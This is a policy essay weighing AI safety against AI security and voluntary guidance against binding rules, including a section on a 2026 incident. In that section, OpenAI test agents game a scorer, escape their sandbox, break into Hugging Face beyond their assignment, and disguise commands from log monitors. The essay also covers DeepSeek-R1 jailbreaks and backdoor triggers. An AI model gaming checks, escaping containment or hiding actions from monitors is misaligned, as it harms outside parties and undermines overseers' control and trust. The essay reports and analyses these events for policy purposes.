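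Brundage nevertheless calls safety "very important" and would prefer to work on both at once. The argument is mainly about lead times. It is persuasive for hardware, because a company that needs a more secure data centre in three years has to start now, whatever it thinks about alignment.

Brundage and Wong also disagree about incentives. In their R Street Institute study, Wong and Saade write that private companies "naturally have strong incentives" to secure their own products. Brundage thinks the incentives are too weak, because a company may never find out that someone has copied its model, and much of the harm would fall on everyone else. Wong is probably right about data leaks, since customers notice them and may leave. Brundage is probably right about model theft, because customers are much less likely to notice a stolen copy in a foreign laboratory.

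The strongest objection to a security-only policy came from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, on the day Britain renamed its institute. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" towards harms with a clear perpetrator, such as fraud and cyberattacks. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. An AI system that malfunctions while running a water supply or an electricity grid could do great damage even if nobody intended harm. The group did not object to the new name and asked only that the American institute keep working on both misuse and faults in the systems themselves.

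Experts quoted in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) also thought the risk depended on how leaders defined safety. The British institute's later work was reassuring, since in July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research. An organisation can evidently call itself a security institute and still study faults inside AI systems if its leaders choose to.

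### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at the company.

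OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which each had to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked, and they recognised that this was outside their assignment. The scorer OpenAI was using did not check how the agents had obtained the proof.

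The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the very large record, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the researchers say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees on the central fact, that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

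Hugging Face suffered an ordinary intrusion, in which the agents used exposed credentials, exploited flaws in its servers and obtained some private data. For OpenAI, the same event was a safety failure. A definition based on intent doesn't fit this case well. If only people can be adversaries, a serious intrusion doesn't count as a security problem. If AI agents can also be adversaries, one company's alignment problem is another company's security threat. Qi and colleagues' approach fits better, because the direction of harm depends on whose system one is protecting. But they describe threats to a system as coming from outside, and these agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

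Wong and Pugh's priorities would have helped Hugging Face, which needed ordinary protection against intruders. They would have helped OpenAI much less, because a team watching for adversarial attacks on its models would have found none. The premise about foreign adversaries does not apply either, since the agents belonged to an American company that American rules could regulate.

Wong and Saade's advice comes much closer to what OpenAI needed. They had recommended sandboxes, strict permissions and logs of an agent's reasoning, and had warned that agents could interact in unexpected ways. OpenAI already had a sandbox, but the agents escaped it by combining several unknown software flaws. It also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before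 the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, because the company improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour during the investigation. Logs are not foolproof either, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests.

These measures could have stopped the attack, but they would not have explained why the agents attempted it. OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary cause, which Wong's working-group article had classified as a security problem two years earlier. During one of the main model's training runs, attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code became more common, and the training reinforced them. Impossible tasks made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks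 that the agents discussed. The company is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, which a policy aimed only at outside attackers would have given it no reason to do.

Relying on alignment work alone would also have been risky. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical", but this did not protect Hugging Face from the others. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. At that scale, even a small proportion of misbehaving agents can do serious harm, so outside defences still matter after training has improved.

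In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called it a "losing battle" to focus solely on securing test environments, because agents with the same motivations will be far more capable in six months. Her forecast could prove too gloomy, since defenders can use the same models to find holes before an agent does. But OpenAI had tested this sandbox and believed it worked.

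The investigation also complicates Brundage's hope that AI can take over much of the safety research later. According to Axios, one of the agents that helped the researchers analyse the incident had taken part in it. Cotra did not believe that it had deceived them, but could not confirm this. Developers need a reliable way to check their current model before they use it to make the next one safer, so they cannot postpone that part of safety research.

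## Voluntary guidance or binding rules?

Wong nearly always prefers that the government advise companies on security rather than give them orders. She asks federal agencies to write guidance that companies may adopt, and Congress to pay for research and testing. But she supports a few binding laws, and her reasons for them sometimes apply equally well to AI developers.

### What Wong asks for

| Who would act | Request | Signed by |
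|---|---|---|
| NIST | Set out how much risk is acceptable when AI runs essential systems | Wong and Pugh, January and March 2025 |
| NIST and CISA | Define what security researchers may do with AI | Wong and Pugh, January and March 2025 |
| CISA, with the regulator for each industry | Write separate AI security frameworks for industries such as energy, finance and transport | Wong and Pugh, January and March 2025 |
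| NIST, CISA and the telecommunications agency NTIA | Issue guidelines for open-source AI | Wong, spring 2025 |
| NIST and the Labor Department | Issue guidelines for people who work with AI agents | Wong and Saade, May 2025 |
| Congress | Fund testing, and consider liability shields graded by risk | All three, in different texts |

In R Street Institute's *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump's Second Administration*, Wong and Pugh first wanted NIST to set risk tolerance limits for federal agencies. By March they wanted guidance that private companies could use too, including advice on where a person should stay in charge. A bank might, for example, let AI dismiss routine fraud alerts but have an employee decide whether to freeze an account.

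Researchers who probe AI systems for weaknesses can break a provider's terms of use or a hacking law. Wong and Pugh expect federal guidelines to let such researchers work "without fear of liability", but NIST and CISA cannot promise that because neither agency can stop a company from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy protects researchers more than any NIST document could, but full protection would take an act of Congress.

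Wong proposed a checklist of tests to run before releasing open models, with extra precautions for uses such as managing a power grid. She and Pugh offered it as an alternative to licensing or certification. The guidelines on agents would help an organisation decide when an agent may act alone, when a person must supervise it, and who is responsible if it fails. Wong and Saade also want CISA to circulate anonymised incident reports so that companies can learn from each other's failures.

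The liability shields would protect developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, from lawsuits over other people's misuse. Grading the risk is difficult because a general-purpose model released for teaching can also write phishing emails. Wong does not settle whether Congress should grade the risk of the model or of its use.

### Why she prefers guidance, and where she wants law

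Wong's main reason is that industries face different dangers. In their comments for the R Street Institute, she and Pugh contrast AI that manages an electrical substation, where a failure could disrupt the grid, with AI that analyses medical records. They want CISA to work with bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is a good argument for tailoring rules to each industry, but tailored rules can be binding. In 2022, for example, Congress went beyond the FDA's guidance and required makers of internet-connected medical devices to submit security plans before approval.

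Wong also worries that fixed rules will fall behind the technology. This criticism is fair for a law that lists particular defences, but much weaker for one that requires a company to keep its models secure and lets its engineers choose how.

Her concern for small developers is well founded, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over many products. But legislators can exempt small firms from a law, and voluntary guidance may still burden those firms if their customers require them to follow it. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the App Association, a trade group, asked NIST in March 2026 not to assume that every developer has the capacity of a giant cloud company.

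Wong and Pugh do want binding law on privacy and data security. They favour a single federal privacy law with security requirements, in place of about 20 state privacy laws. Existing federal requirements cover only certain industries, so some companies that hold sensitive data probably protect it badly. China could steal that data and use AI to work out, for example, who might be an intelligence asset. In January 2025 they suggested that Congress could let a body such as the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, pilot baseline security rules across industries.

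Wong and Pugh seem to oppose binding rules only when they single out AI. They want to keep AI-specific provisions out of the privacy law because they think privacy rules should cover every technology. This position is coherent, but it leaves a gap. A data security law could punish a company that leaked its users' conversations, but it would probably not apply to a company that let someone steal its model, since a model's parameters are mostly not personal data. Wong and Pugh justify the law by pointing to careless companies and foreign thieves, which are just as much a problem for AI models.

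### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download. Within days, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database exposed to the internet that contained chat histories and secret keys, Axios reported in *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). Other researchers jailbroke R1, wording requests to get past its safeguards, and obtained malware scripts, phishing templates and instructions for incendiary devices. Some American commentators wanted to ban the model or even make downloading it a crime.

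In R Street Institute's *DeepSeek's Cybersecurity Failures Expose a Bigger Risk*, Wong called a ban on open models like R1 "shortsighted". Microsoft had needed only days to add R1 to Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI products, where it could control and monitor the model. Wong suggested that independent developers do something similar on servers with no connection to outside networks. She also argued that an American ban would barely affect the model's use elsewhere, because it was already public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

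Isolated hosting deals well with the leak. The exposed database belonged to DeepSeek's own service, so a company that runs R1 on its own servers never sends its conversations there. Isolated hosting does less about jailbreaks, because the weakness is in the model itself. CAISI reported in autumn 2025 that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Microsoft can filter requests and watch for abuse, but a criminal with a private copy will do neither. Lawfare, a website on national security law, published a similar argument for locally controlled servers, in which malicious users were also the main concern.

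Backdoors are another limit on this approach. Just Security, another legal website, warned that a downloaded DeepSeek model might contain harmful behaviour as well as ordinary software flaws. An isolated server would stop malicious code from reaching the network. But if the model wrote insecure software whenever it saw a trigger, the company's own programmers would install that software outside the isolated environment.

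Wong did not oppose every limit. In March 2025 she and Pugh recommended "exploring necessary restrictions on foreign AI models like DeepSeek", without saying which ones. Banning such models from government devices or power stations would fit both positions. It would keep a suspect model out of the most sensitive places, where authorities could enforce the ban, and researchers elsewhere could still study the model.

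### California's bill and the federal plan

California's SB 1047, introduced in early 2024, is Wong's main example of regulation that went too far. In her open-source study for the R Street Institute, she writes that the bill would have made developers certify that their models "posed no potential harm".

That overstates the bill. The final version applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. They would also have had to protect their models from theft and hire outside auditors. An early draft was closer to Wong's description, because it let a developer escape most duties by certifying that a model lacked dangerous capabilities.

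Wong also reports that opponents argued the bill would be particularly hard on smaller developers. The cost threshold excluded nearly all of them, although they might have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped releasing open models for fear of lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Wong, Newsom thought it was too imprecise and might stifle innovation. But Newsom also complained that it did not cover smaller models, which could be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Wong's own view is close to the last objection. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk and securing unreleased models.

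Wong was much happier with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which set more than 90 federal policy goals. In the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025), she praised it for making cybersecurity a foundation of AI policy and for supporting open models. She welcomed a planned centre for sharing information about AI threats and an update to CISA's instructions for handling incidents. She also approved of keeping foreign adversaries' hardware and software out of the physical systems that support American AI, which is a prohibition rather than advice. Her main reservation was that success would depend on "the rigor of our follow-through".

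### The case for binding rules

Brundage's worry about weak incentives is the usual economic argument for regulation. Suppose that better protection would cost a developer $20 million a year and save it $5 million in expected losses, while saving everyone else $100 million. A developer that counts only its own losses won't pay for the protection. NIST can tell the developer what to buy, but that doesn't change the developer's calculation the way a fine or a likely lawsuit does.

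Wong accepts parts of this argument. She and Saade concede in their study for the R Street Institute that some risks from agents have no clear owner. The research funding they ask for would help companies that do not know how to reduce those risks, but would do little about companies that know how and decide it is not worth the money. Wong also admits in the open-source study that voluntary frameworks leave questions about enforcement unanswered.

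Liability shields could make this worse, because a company that cannot lose a lawsuit has less reason to be careful. Congress could avoid the problem by protecting only developers who follow NIST's guidance, which would remain voluntary. Texas's 2025 AI law similarly gives companies a defence in some state enforcement cases if they substantially follow NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Wong and Pugh suggest a comparable safe harbour for companies that adopt privacy technology in good faith.

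The case for binding rules is probably strongest for incident reporting, since a company that reports its own failure risks lawsuits and bad publicity. After AI agents escaped from several test environments in summer 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold wanted reporting to be mandatory and the government to have the power to investigate serious incidents.

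The best objection to binding rules is that officials may abuse them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned against giving the government a power it could use to hold models hostage for political concessions. A narrow duty to secure models and report incidents would be harder to abuse in this way than a power to approve each release.

The European Union's AI Act already imposes narrow binding duties. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk (roughly the most powerful ones) must protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

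Article 15 covers AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. It requires protection against data poisoning, altered inputs and attacks on confidential data, all of which Wong warns about. But companies do not have to comply yet, because an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

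The Act shows that a legislature can make security mandatory without prescribing every technical step. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, or show that they meet the duty in another way. This answers much of Wong's concern about outdated rules. The delay to the high-risk duties supports another part of her case, because the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready in time.

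### What NIST has produced so far

Wong and Saade asked for guidance on agents in May 2025. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) followed in January. It covered poisoned models, hidden instructions, and agents that do damage without an attacker. More than 80 organisations and individuals had sent substantive answers by March.

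*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back their adoption. Respondents thought established cybersecurity practices still mattered but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards, which is close to what Wong and Saade had proposed.

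The answers also contained useful details. According to the Technology Policy Institute, several respondents argued that a company should not rely on the model to refuse malicious instructions, and should add a separate layer of software that enforces fixed limits. Two of them cited attacks that got past defences inside the model more than 90% of the time. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while using access its owner gave it. Companies may share such information more readily with an agency that cannot punish them. Trade associations mostly asked for voluntary guidance, but their members would have to pay to comply with anything stricter, so their agreement with Wong is weak evidence that voluntary guidance is enough.

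The guidance is taking a long time. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It is also writing a set of "overlays" that adapt its catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI, including agents. NIST plans to finish the whole set in 2027, "pending available resources" (*COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, it published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents, with remedies, open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

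Wong and Saade may therefore wait two years for finished federal controls on agents. This delay weakens the claim that voluntary guidance can keep up with technology better than law. Wong's worry about follow-through also seems justified, given NIST's caveat about resources. Agencies can move faster after an emergency. In October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and NIST's centre, by then renamed CAISSI, issued voluntary advice on containing AI agents during tests, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Agents from several companies had already broken out by then.

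Nobody appears to have published figures on how many developers follow NIST's AI security guidance, so it is hard to know whether it changes what companies do. The federal testing programme is the best sign that it might. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for testing before release since 2024, and the James Madison Institute notes that many other leading developers later joined. This shows that some prominent companies will cooperate without a legal duty, but not that they will fix an expensive problem that testers find, or that less visible companies will take part.

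Guidance can also gain force over time. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) suggests that regulators may use the Cyber AI Profile to judge whether a company has been diligent. A company that ignored it might then have trouble defending itself after a breach.

### The 2026 federal testing framework

In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

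That assurance soon became hard to believe. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, makes much the same complaint.

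The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A developer without a copy therefore cannot be sure whether its next model is covered or which tests the model has to pass.

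This case is not a fair test of the guidance that Wong recommends, because NIST publishes its advice, invites comments and has no power to take a model off the market. But the case does weaken the assumption that companies are free to decide for themselves if there are no AI laws. The Commerce Department could use its existing export controls without a new law or a public standard. Wong and Pugh wanted clear guidance to reduce uncertainty for companies, and a published law with a right of appeal would do that better than an unpublished framework that officials call voluntary.

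In October the White House and leading AI companies also released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation. But the companies made the commitment four months after the Commerce Department forced one of their competitors to withdraw its best models, so it is poor evidence of what AI companies would do if they were really free to refuse.
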